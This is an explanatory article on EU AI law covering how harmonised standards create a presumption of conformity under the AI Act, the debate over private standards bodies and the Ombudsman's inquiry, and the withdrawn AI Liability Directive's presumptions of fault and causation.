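# Harmonised standards and liability presumptions in EU law on AI

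## How following a technical standard counts as compliance with the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed requirements cover certain uses and product categories of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure.

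A company can use a harmonised standard to find out what is appropriate for its product. This is a European technical standard that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the company follows a standard that the Commission has officially cited, its system benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that public authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

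The arrangement is much older than AI regulation. Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing the technical detail into legislation, which the member states had to approve unanimously. This was slow, and the products often changed before the rules did. On 7 May 1985 the Council, where the national governments meet, adopted a resolution on a "new approach", under which product laws would state only essential requirements and European standards bodies would work out the technical detail. The standards remained voluntary, but a manufacturer that didn't follow them had to prove by other means that its product met the essential requirements. In 2008 the EU overhauled the scheme as the New Legislative Framework, which, according to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, now covers the older New Approach laws. The preamble to that year's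 framework decision states that the presumption "should enhance recourse to compliance with harmonised standards", which means it is intended to reward manufacturers for using them.

Under a rebuttable presumption, once someone proves one fact, a court or authority treats a second fact as established unless the other side disproves it. Many legal systems, for example, presume that a married woman's husband is the father of her child, but a genetic test can rebut this. Under the AI Act, a system shown to conform to a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

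These rules help a regulator decide whether a company may sell a product. A court hearing a compensation claim decides who pays for the harm. It may apply fault liability, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, or strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. EU law also has presumptions about liability, including a presumption that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements, but these are separate rules that apply under different conditions.

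### From request to citation

Article 40 of the AI Act contains the presumption of conformity, which attaches to a standard only after a process involving several bodies. The Commission first sends a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission says it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the provider's quality management system. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Experts on their joint AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which dates from June 2021, write the text. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and counsellors to spot quality problems early, but they do not draft. National standards bodies then comment on a public draft and vote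 on the final version.

A successful vote produces a European standard with no special legal effect. The Commission still has to review the text against the Act. If it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it cites the standard by publishing its reference (essentially its number and title) in the EU's Official Journal. Tretow (2026), in the European law journal *ZEuS*, points out that standards written by private organisations acquire "de facto" force in the single market only at this moment. Following a cited standard is voluntary, but a company that departs from one takes on work and risk that its competitors avoid.

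The Commission cites standards under Article 10(6) of the Standardisation Regulation (No 1025/2012), which Article 40 of the AI Act refers to by number. This legal basis may soon change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

Under Article 40(1), a system that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that" the standard covers them. For example, a provider that follows a cited standard on logging gains a presumption about record-keeping under Article 12, but not about the quality of its training data under Article 10. Each cited AI Act standard has an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

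An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that a system fails the legal requirement even though the provider followed the standard. Because the standard itself is sometimes at fault, the 2008 framework decision lets member states and the Commission object to a standard that does not entirely satisfy the law, and the Commission may decline to cite it. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can also order corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption therefore makes compliance much easier to show, but does not guarantee that the product can stay on sale.

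### When standards decide who checks the system

If suitable standards fail to appear, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own, by implementing act. It may do so only if two conditions are met. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and either no organisation accepted the request or the standard was late, did not match the request, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, no cited standard may already cover the requirement, and none may be expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption as harmonised standards. They are somewhat more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

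Whether a provider follows a technical standard affects how it proves compliance and, for biometric systems, also who carries out the conformity assessment. This assessment is the check before sale that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment and education, the provider does the assessment itself whether or not it has followed any standard. The eighth is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation of people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. A start-up selling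 emotion-recognition software therefore has a strong commercial reason to apply every relevant standard in full, including clauses it thinks are ill-suited to its product.

A similar rule applies to ordinary products that contain AI. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied AI standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act. The same regulation moves machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own sectoral law. Until that law has AI standards of its own, meeting the AI Act's standards also creates a presumption of conformity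 under the machinery rules.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can sign a code of practice endorsed by the Commission and use it to show compliance, but they still bear the burden of proof. According to the preamble of the 2026 amendments, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so signing one is not equivalent to following a harmonised standard, although many people treat it that way. Article 40(1) also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and a cited standard of that kind would carry the presumption. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is right as a contrast with the codes but overlooks the common specifications of Article 41.

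### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to be adopted and then cited in the Official Journal. A quality management system here is the set of documented procedures by which a provider makes sure that its AI systems comply with the Act and continue to do so. Article 17 requires one. JTC 21 put a draft out for comment in October 2025, and the members' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Adoption alone gave it no special legal effect, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) described the citation as still to come. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La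 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

Annex ZA links this standard to the Act. It describes the legal requirements the standard aims to meet, so a provider has to read it to know how far the standard can help it comply. The October 2025 draft, listed as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses that closely follow the duties in Article 17. They cover a strategy for regulatory compliance, responsibilities within the company, data management, control of changes to a system, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. The draft separates these from the Act's "essential requirements", which it lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each essential requirement, the provider must choose a further method, which can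 be other cited standards, common specifications, uncited standards, or a technical solution of its own. The draft's example of the last is a company that develops its own method for an AI fall detector after a thorough risk assessment.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286 fully. It has a procedure for managing data, a named person in charge of it and a record of every change. An authority then finds that the training data under-represent older applicants and that the software lowers their rankings. Following EN 18286 does not settle the matter, because the authority's complaint under Article 10 is about the data, and the standard covers the procedures for managing them.

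For high-risk systems, the presumption in Article 40(1) covers "the requirements set out in Section 2" of Chapter III, that is, Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 addresses the quality management duties in Article 17, which is in Section 3. On a literal reading, then, conformity with a quality management standard creates no presumption under Article 40(1), even if the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

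Several things support the literal reading. In a recital to its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the Article 40 presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. The draft of EN 18286 also places the essential requirements in Section 2, although the heading of its Annex ZA refers to the relationship between the standard and "essential requirements". EU legislators dealt with the same problem in Article 8 of the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation by expressly extending the presumption to quality management systems and other duties of manufacturers, but the AI Act contains no such sentence.

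On the other side, the Commission requested a quality management standard, reviewed it and cited it, which suggests that the standard has some legal effect. The 2026 amendments also added a paragraph to Article 40(2), under which the Commission must request further standards to ease joint compliance with the AI Act and other product laws. The new paragraph mentions a presumption of conformity that covers the duties in both Section 2 and Section 3, so its drafters evidently believed that a presumption for Section 3 was possible. But the same amendments did not change Article 40(1).

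The literal reading seems better supported by the text, while the broader one fits better with the institutions' practice. The difference may be small in day-to-day supervision, since an authority is unlikely to challenge a provider that has followed a standard the Commission reviewed for this purpose. It would matter in a contested case, where the provider might still have to prove compliance with Article 17, with the standard serving only as good evidence. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything" is too strong on either reading. The page's description of a "clearer route" to showing conformity with Article 17 is easier to defend.

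The standards for the Section 2 requirements were further behind. In May 2026 the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft still open to comment from members. In July the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), were also drafts. Without cited standards or common specifications for Section 2, a biometric provider cannot qualify for self-assessment. EN 18286 does not help, because Article 43(1) concerns compliance with the Section 2 requirements.

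These delays, which began when JTC 21 missed its first deadlines, are a major reason the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and its preamble lists the late arrival of standards as one of the reasons. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Providers that adopted EN 18286 on the day of its citation were therefore more than a year ahead of the duty it addresses.

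### James Elliott Construction

No court has ruled on the legal effect of a cited AI standard in a dispute over those duties. The closest guide is *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in October 2016. A builder had used aggregate (crushed stone) from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The aggregate contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell, and the repairs cost about €1.5 million. The builder sued under Irish sale-of-goods law, which treats such contracts as including a term that the goods are of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose.

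A harmonised standard, EN 13242:2002, covered aggregates. Under the Construction Products Directive of 1989, products that conformed to such a standard were presumed fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that presumption governed the builder's claim. It also asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private organisation had written it.

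The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It reasoned that although a private body drafts the standard, the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, the essential requirements in the legislation constrain the drafting, and the standard's legal effects depend on publication. One consequence of that holding came in March 2024, when the Court recognised in *Public.Resource.Org* an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, as the European Commission (2024) acknowledges in a decision on standards for medical devices.

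On the builder's claim, the Court held that the presumption did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were of merchantable quality or fit for their purpose under general sales law. The directive aimed to remove barriers to trade in construction products and did not harmonise the terms implied by national law in a contract of sale. The standard also did not bind the Irish courts on how a party had to prove that the stone matched the contract, or as of what time.

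Article 40 of the AI Act has the same structure. It covers conformity with the Act's own requirements, not contracts or compensation. A provider sued by a dissatisfied customer could show that it had followed every cited standard, and the judge could give that real weight as evidence of careful work, but *James Elliott* suggests that the judge would not have to presume anything from it. The ruling involved a contract between two companies and an older directive, so applying it to AI is an inference, if a fairly safe one. The ruling also leaves open how a court should treat compliance when an injured claimant never had a contract with the provider.

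## Should private standards bodies set these rules?

Because a cited standard sets out what regulators are to accept, its drafters have a large say in what the AI Act requires in practice. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected to this in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, within months of the Commission's proposal for the Act. They called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors under the draft, although it mentioned neither, and expected "the real rule-making" to happen in standardisation. They argued that the requirements leave value judgements open, that the presumption of conformity makes a voluntary standard close to binding, and that private standards bodies lack the expertise, balance and accountability to make such judgements.

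### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Article 9, on risk management, shows how much the requirements leave open. The 2021 draft required that the risk remaining after a provider's precautions "is judged acceptable", but it didn't specify who judges or by what measure. The final Act keeps this test in Article 9(5) in nearly the same words. Veale, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, lists questions that a risk management standard would face, including whether risks to groups count as well as risks to individuals, whether stereotyping counts or only a lost loan or job, and whether the provider has to talk to the people affected.

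Suppose software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 4% of qualified younger applicants and 7% of qualified older ones. If a standard permits a gap of up to five percentage points, the standards body has decided how much unequal treatment the law allows. It could instead tell the company to choose and document its own limit. Veale counts that as a value choice too, because the company would still be presumed to comply with the Act. A standard that only repeated the Act would avoid the problem but be of little use.

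One reply is that product standards have always contained such judgements. A limit on how quickly a toy may burn reflects a view about how much danger to children is tolerable, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that even technical safety standards set thresholds of acceptable risk. The European Commission also reviews the drafts. In a 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it describes a checklist under which standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements, use wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices", and contain reproducible tests. Where the law says only "acceptable", a standard can hardly meet all these conditions, since a test needs a pass mark and choosing one means interpreting the law.

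Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that the comparison with product safety fails for fundamental rights. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends heavily on context and is for a court to decide, so compliance with a standard cannot establish it in advance. Standards normally set thresholds for properties such as fire resistance, but doing so for unfairness would mean accepting some level of discrimination.

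Even the choice of measure can hide a decision about rights. One face recognition system might have a 3% error rate for each of five ethnic groups, while another has a 1% error rate for four of the groups and 11% for the fifth. Both average 3%, so a standard based on the average would rate them equally. Comparing the best and worst groups would show the difference, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that a slight change in parameters can completely change the result of such a comparison.

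Under this proposal, standards would define terms, measurement methods and procedures for assessing risk, while regulators and judges would decide which scores are good enough. This would keep the hardest judgements with public bodies. But companies would lose legal certainty, the main thing they want from a harmonised standard, because a provider could follow every clause and still not know whether its product was fair enough.

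Their argument is also narrower than it first appears, because the presumption covers only the AI Act's own requirements. The Act's preamble leaves existing EU law on fundamental rights in place, so a rejected job applicant could still bring a discrimination claim. Conformity with a standard therefore doesn't legally certify that a system respects rights, though customers may believe it does. Gornet and Maxwell point out that consumers already misunderstand the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product complies with EU law. Breast implants and glucose monitors have carried the mark despite serious defects.

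### How voluntary the standards are

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that following a harmonised standard is cheaper and safer than working from the Act itself, whose requirements are often too general to apply directly. The 2021 draft also put legal pressure on providers to use standards. It required them to take account of the state of the art "as reflected in relevant harmonised standards" when managing risk, and required logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The final Act drops both passages. Article 8 still refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, but doesn't require providers to look for it in standards.

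This part of the critique is therefore weaker as a point about the Act's wording, but providers still face commercial pressure to follow the standards. Gornet and Maxwell cite Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court of Justice in a 2023 case on access to standards and thought that no manufacturer would risk departing from one. That may be too strong for a large AI company with its own lawyers and testing teams. It is more plausible for small firms, and for biometric systems, where applying the standards can let the provider avoid an outside assessment. Nobody can yet measure the effect for AI, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

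### Accountability for private rule-making

The remaining objection is to the standards bodies themselves. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, consumer groups lack the money to take part properly in standardisation, and most communities affected by AI have no experience of it. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. Gornet and Maxwell add that standards bodies are not experts in fundamental rights. The Commission seems to have recognised this problem, since an early draft of its request told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights.

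Relying on private standards bodies also raises a constitutional problem, because in the *Meroni* cases of 1958 the Court of Justice limited the power of European institutions to delegate discretion to outside bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the system of harmonised standards depends on treating standardisation as private activity, free from review by the courts. If the courts review standards as law, they come close to admitting that private bodies make law, and a challenger can then argue that the delegation is unlawful.

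The usual answer, which draws on *James Elliott*, is that the Commission remains in control of the process. Medina went further and described the Commission as the institution that adopts harmonised standards, with CEN and CENELEC as preparatory bodies. This answer depends on how much control the Commission has. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements. It does have the power to refuse to cite a bad standard, but that power is harder to use when companies are already waiting for the text.

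The final Act deals with some of this. Article 40(3) requires participants in standardisation to work towards balanced representation and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders, and the Commission can adopt common specifications if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Neither provision gives affected people a vote. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper on the final law, still calls for more independent and participatory oversight.

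### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, tried to count the members of JTC 21 and identified 143 participants. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) says 55% of them came from companies or consultancies. In questions that the European Commission (2025) answered in January 2025, the group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group had to research affiliations itself, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

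However, according to the Commission, the committee's own survey shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The committee's inclusiveness task group, led by the European Trade Union Confederation, launched the survey on 14 March 2025 and asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represent.

Both figures could be accurate, and consultants may explain much of the difference. The campaign group counted consultancies with companies, while the survey put "independents" on the other side, so a self-employed consultant could be counted in either group. In a list of 143 people with 55% on the corporate side, moving seven or eight would reverse the majority. The survey also depends on who answered and how they described themselves, and the campaign group's count depends on whom it could identify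 and how it classified them.

Neither figure is a good measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write draft clauses, which a charity with one part-time expert can't match. A consultant may also have clients whom other members don't know about, and the campaign group wants consultants to name them. The survey is compatible with industry being the largest single group, but a corporate majority that includes consultancies doesn't show that a few large technology firms control the drafting. The Commission has no official statistics that would settle the matter.

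The Commission defends a large role for industry. It argues that writing technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and that companies are the standards' main users. It also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. Other interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants for all its standardisation work. But small firms are still businesses, so their leadership of a working group doesn't resolve the complaint that the people affected by AI are missing.

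### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the public to see experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and it asked for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September, and the Commission replied on 12 February 2026.

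The reply describes closer supervision than critics of the system often assume. Seven Commission officials are observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit of the AI Office that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

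The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. The Act aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a system designed around an organisation's own objectives may miss. This refusal is better evidence of independence than the number of officials involved, since accepting a finished standard would have been an easy way to save time.

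The Commission also points to a further safeguard, the right of Parliament and the member states to object formally to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. According to the reply, this happens after the standard has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Parliament can therefore require a decision, but the Commission makes it, so the complaint about the missing veto still stands.

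Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards go through "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. The decision also noted the Commission's efforts to increase civil society participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

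The finding supports the Commission on supervision, the point on which the constitutional defence most depends. It is not, however, a ruling on *Meroni*. The Ombudsman judges whether EU institutions have behaved properly, but cannot bind them and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

### Access to the standards and the drafts

Standards bodies sell their standards, typically for a few hundred euros each. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, relying on an exception in EU access law that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people may need to read them to check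 whether a product complies.

The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards, and Gornet and Maxwell note that it also left unclear whether the EU must publish them automatically or only disclose them on request. For the AI Act, the timing of disclosure matters more. The Court's reasoning implies a public interest in disclosing EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it, but drafters make the difficult choices long before citation.

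The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and expert contributions are not part of EU law, so the judgment creates no overriding public interest in their disclosure. It adds that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. That seems the better reading, since the judgment neither requires their disclosure nor rules out a public interest in it.

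Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and JTC 21 has a website and a public newsletter, but they can't easily find out who proposed a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Publishing affiliations alone would settle much of the argument about membership without giving away any text that the standards bodies sell.

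### Delays and the 2012 regulation

In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI Act standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025, but the first appeared in October 2026. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, attributes delays partly to the difficulty of agreeing on which standards to write and what each should cover. Some of this difficulty comes from the need for consensus, because drafting usually takes longer when more groups take part and disagree about what counts as an acceptable risk.

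CEN and CENELEC agreed exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard approved at the enquiry stage could be published without a separate formal vote. The measures make sense for companies that need the standards, but a smaller drafting group and one fewer vote give outsiders less chance to change the text. The Commission said in February 2026 that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and had no plans at that stage for common specifications.

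Most of the safeguards in the Commission's defence come from Regulation 1025/2012. Article 5 requires standards bodies to encourage the participation of consumers, small firms, and environmental and social groups. Article 10 provides for the Commission to assess finished standards, Article 11 allows formal objections, and Article 24 requires annual reports on transparency and participation. The Commission's own 2025 evaluation of the regulation found that long procedures, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies are governed and a lack of expertise still hold back the groups that Article 5 is meant to help. The Commission's 2026 proposal would repeal the regulation, so the strength of these safeguards will depend on what replaces it. Parliament and the Council can amend the proposal, and Parliament could use the negotiations to seek the veto it lacks.

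## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and its presumption of causation

Some AI systems will harm people even if they pass every check before sale, and the AI Act does not compensate those people. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help them sue. It would have left each country's fault-based liability rules in place but made it easier for an injured person to get evidence and prove that the defendant's fault had affected what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

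In a fault claim, the injured person usually has to prove the damage, the defendant's fault and the causal link between them. If a mechanic leaves a bolt loose and the brakes fail, an expert can trace the crash to the bolt. A careless choice of training data is much harder to trace, because its effects are spread across a model that the injured person can't inspect. The preamble to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) warns that proof may be "excessively difficult, if not impossible". The Commission also worried about businesses, because it expected member states to respond with different rules of their own. It estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market.

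Suppose a 58-year-old engineer applies for a job online. The employer's recruitment software scores the applicants and automatically rejects those with low scores, including her. Its developer trained it mostly on the records of younger employees. Suppose also that national law already provides compensation for losses from a discriminatory rejection if someone was at fault. The example needs this assumption because the directive would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones.

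### Disclosure of evidence

Recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider has to keep technical documentation and logs, but the Act gives the engineer no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order their disclosure. Before suing, she would have had to ask the software company or the employer for the evidence and be refused. She would also have needed enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a pattern of younger applicants with similar qualifications passing the screening. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to consider trade secrets. It might have ordered test results broken down by age, but not the whole source code.

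If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed such an order, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption with other evidence. A refusal before the court became involved would not have triggered it.

### The three conditions for presuming causation

The engineer's case has two causal links, one from the company's fault to the software's output (her low score and automatic rejection) and one from that output to her loss. Under Article 4(1), courts would have presumed only the first link, and only if three conditions were all met.

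The first condition was fault, which the claimant had to prove unless the court presumed it under Article 3(5). It had to consist of a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". For claims against the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4(2) accepted only breaches of certain AI Act duties:

- using training, validation and testing data that met the Act's quality criteria
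- designing the system to be sufficiently transparent
- designing it so that people could oversee it effectively
- achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- immediately correcting a system that did not comply, or withdrawing or recalling it

The engineer would rely on the duty about data. The list of duties did not include record-keeping, quality management or risk management, although the court had to consider what the provider had done to manage risks when deciding whether it had breached a listed duty.

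The proposal had a separate rule for "users" (called "deployers" in the final AI Act), such as the employer. A user of a high-risk system would have been at fault if it did not follow the instructions for using or monitoring the system, did not suspend it when appropriate, or fed it irrelevant data. For instance, the employer might have been at fault if the instructions required a recruiter to check automatic rejections and the employer had switched that step off. According to the preamble, breaches of other duties could also count against users.

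Under the second condition, it had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The engineer would probably meet this condition, because software trained on data that included few older workers may well score an older applicant too low. She would not meet it if the company's only fault was failing to file a document with an authority, which the preamble gives as an example of a fault unlikely to affect what a system does.

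For the third condition, the engineer had to prove that the output caused her damage. The automatic rejection clearly kept her off the shortlist, but with 200 applicants for one vacancy, she might not have got the job anyway. If national law compensates only lost salary, she might have to show that the employer would probably have hired her. Causation would be much easier to prove under a law that compensates the discriminatory exclusion itself.

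The example also depends on the rejection being automatic. According to the preamble, the directive did not need to cover damage from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account, because causation would be no harder to prove than usual. If a recruiter had read the engineer's score before rejecting her, the directive might not have helped her. The preamble's reasoning is unconvincing for recruitment, since a recruiter who trusts a biased score passes the bias on, and the applicant still can't see how the software produced it.

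Even if a claimant met all three conditions, Article 4(4) ruled out the presumption for a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. This gave companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over. For other AI systems, Article 4(5) allowed the presumption only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

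The defendant could also rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For example, the software company might rescore the engineer's application with a version trained on balanced data and get the same result. It might also show that the software rejected her under a fixed rule requiring a licence she lacked.

Strict product liability would not help the engineer, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, not the loss of a job. It also applies to manufacturers and others who supply a product, not to an employer that uses one. The 2022 proposal covered fault claims against anyone, for any type of damage that the applicable law compensates.

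### The effect of following a cited standard

Following a cited standard on data quality would have helped the software company on the first condition. According to the preamble, courts would establish a breach of an EU requirement under the rules that impose it, and the AI Act's rules include the presumption of conformity. In *James Elliott*, the presumption did not bind the Irish courts because they were applying general sales law. Under Article 4(2), a court would have been deciding whether the company had breached the AI Act itself, so the company would have had a better argument that the presumption applied, though no court has had to decide this.

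If the presumption did apply, the engineer would have had to prove that the data breached Article 10 of the AI Act even though the company had followed the standard. She might have shown, for example, that the standard's sampling method missed older applicants. Once she had proved the breach, compliance with the standard would not have been a defence. EN 18286, on quality management, would have been less useful to the company.

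The presumption of conformity could also have conflicted with the presumed breach under Article 3(5) if a company said it had followed the standard but disobeyed a disclosure order. The proposal had no rule for this. The company would probably have struggled to prove that it had followed the standard, since it might have needed the withheld records to do so.

### Criticism from both sides

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker was an early critic of the proposed directive and the accompanying revision of the Product Liability Directive, calling the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022). He later wrote an impact study requested by Parliament's legal affairs committee, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), which found that the Commission had not fully explored the options and had cut short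 its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. The study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability.

Hacker's study concluded that a directive was still necessary. According to the law firm Noerr's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), the study found that the revised Product Liability Directive does not adequately cover discrimination, personality rights or purely financial loss. The engineer's claim is among those not adequately covered.

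A second study for the committee, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), was harsher. In one of its examples, a car whose driver can switch automated driving on or off leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. To prove that the AI's output caused the damage, the owner of the parked vehicle may first have to find out whether the software or the driver was in control. Bertolini calls this circular, because the claimant has to prove the hardest part of causation before getting any help with it. The objection is strong when people and software share control, but weaker for an automatic rejection, where the link between the output and the lost opportunity is easier to see.

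Bertolini also argues that the presumption would not have covered breaches of general duties, such as traffic rules. This is right for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4(2) gave a closed list of the duties that counted. But it is too broad for other defendants, since Article 4(1) referred to duties in EU or national law and the preamble mentioned traffic rules.

According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), the directive would have shifted the focus of discrimination cases from how a system came to discriminate to who had breached a duty. That could help a claimant who mainly wants compensation, but it might leave the cause of the bias undiscovered.

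In the Commission's consultation before the proposal, most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate, and businesses warned against fully reversing the burden of proof. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions partly for this reason. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee nevertheless called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records.

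The claim that the directive was unnecessary is most convincing for physical injuries, which the revised Product Liability Directive already covers, and least convincing for discrimination. Bertolini responds to the concern about the burden on firms by arguing that liability rules create hardly any compliance costs because they apply only after harm has occurred. That understates the cost, since companies have to buy insurance beforehand and may have to pay lawyers to contest disclosure orders even when they have done nothing wrong.

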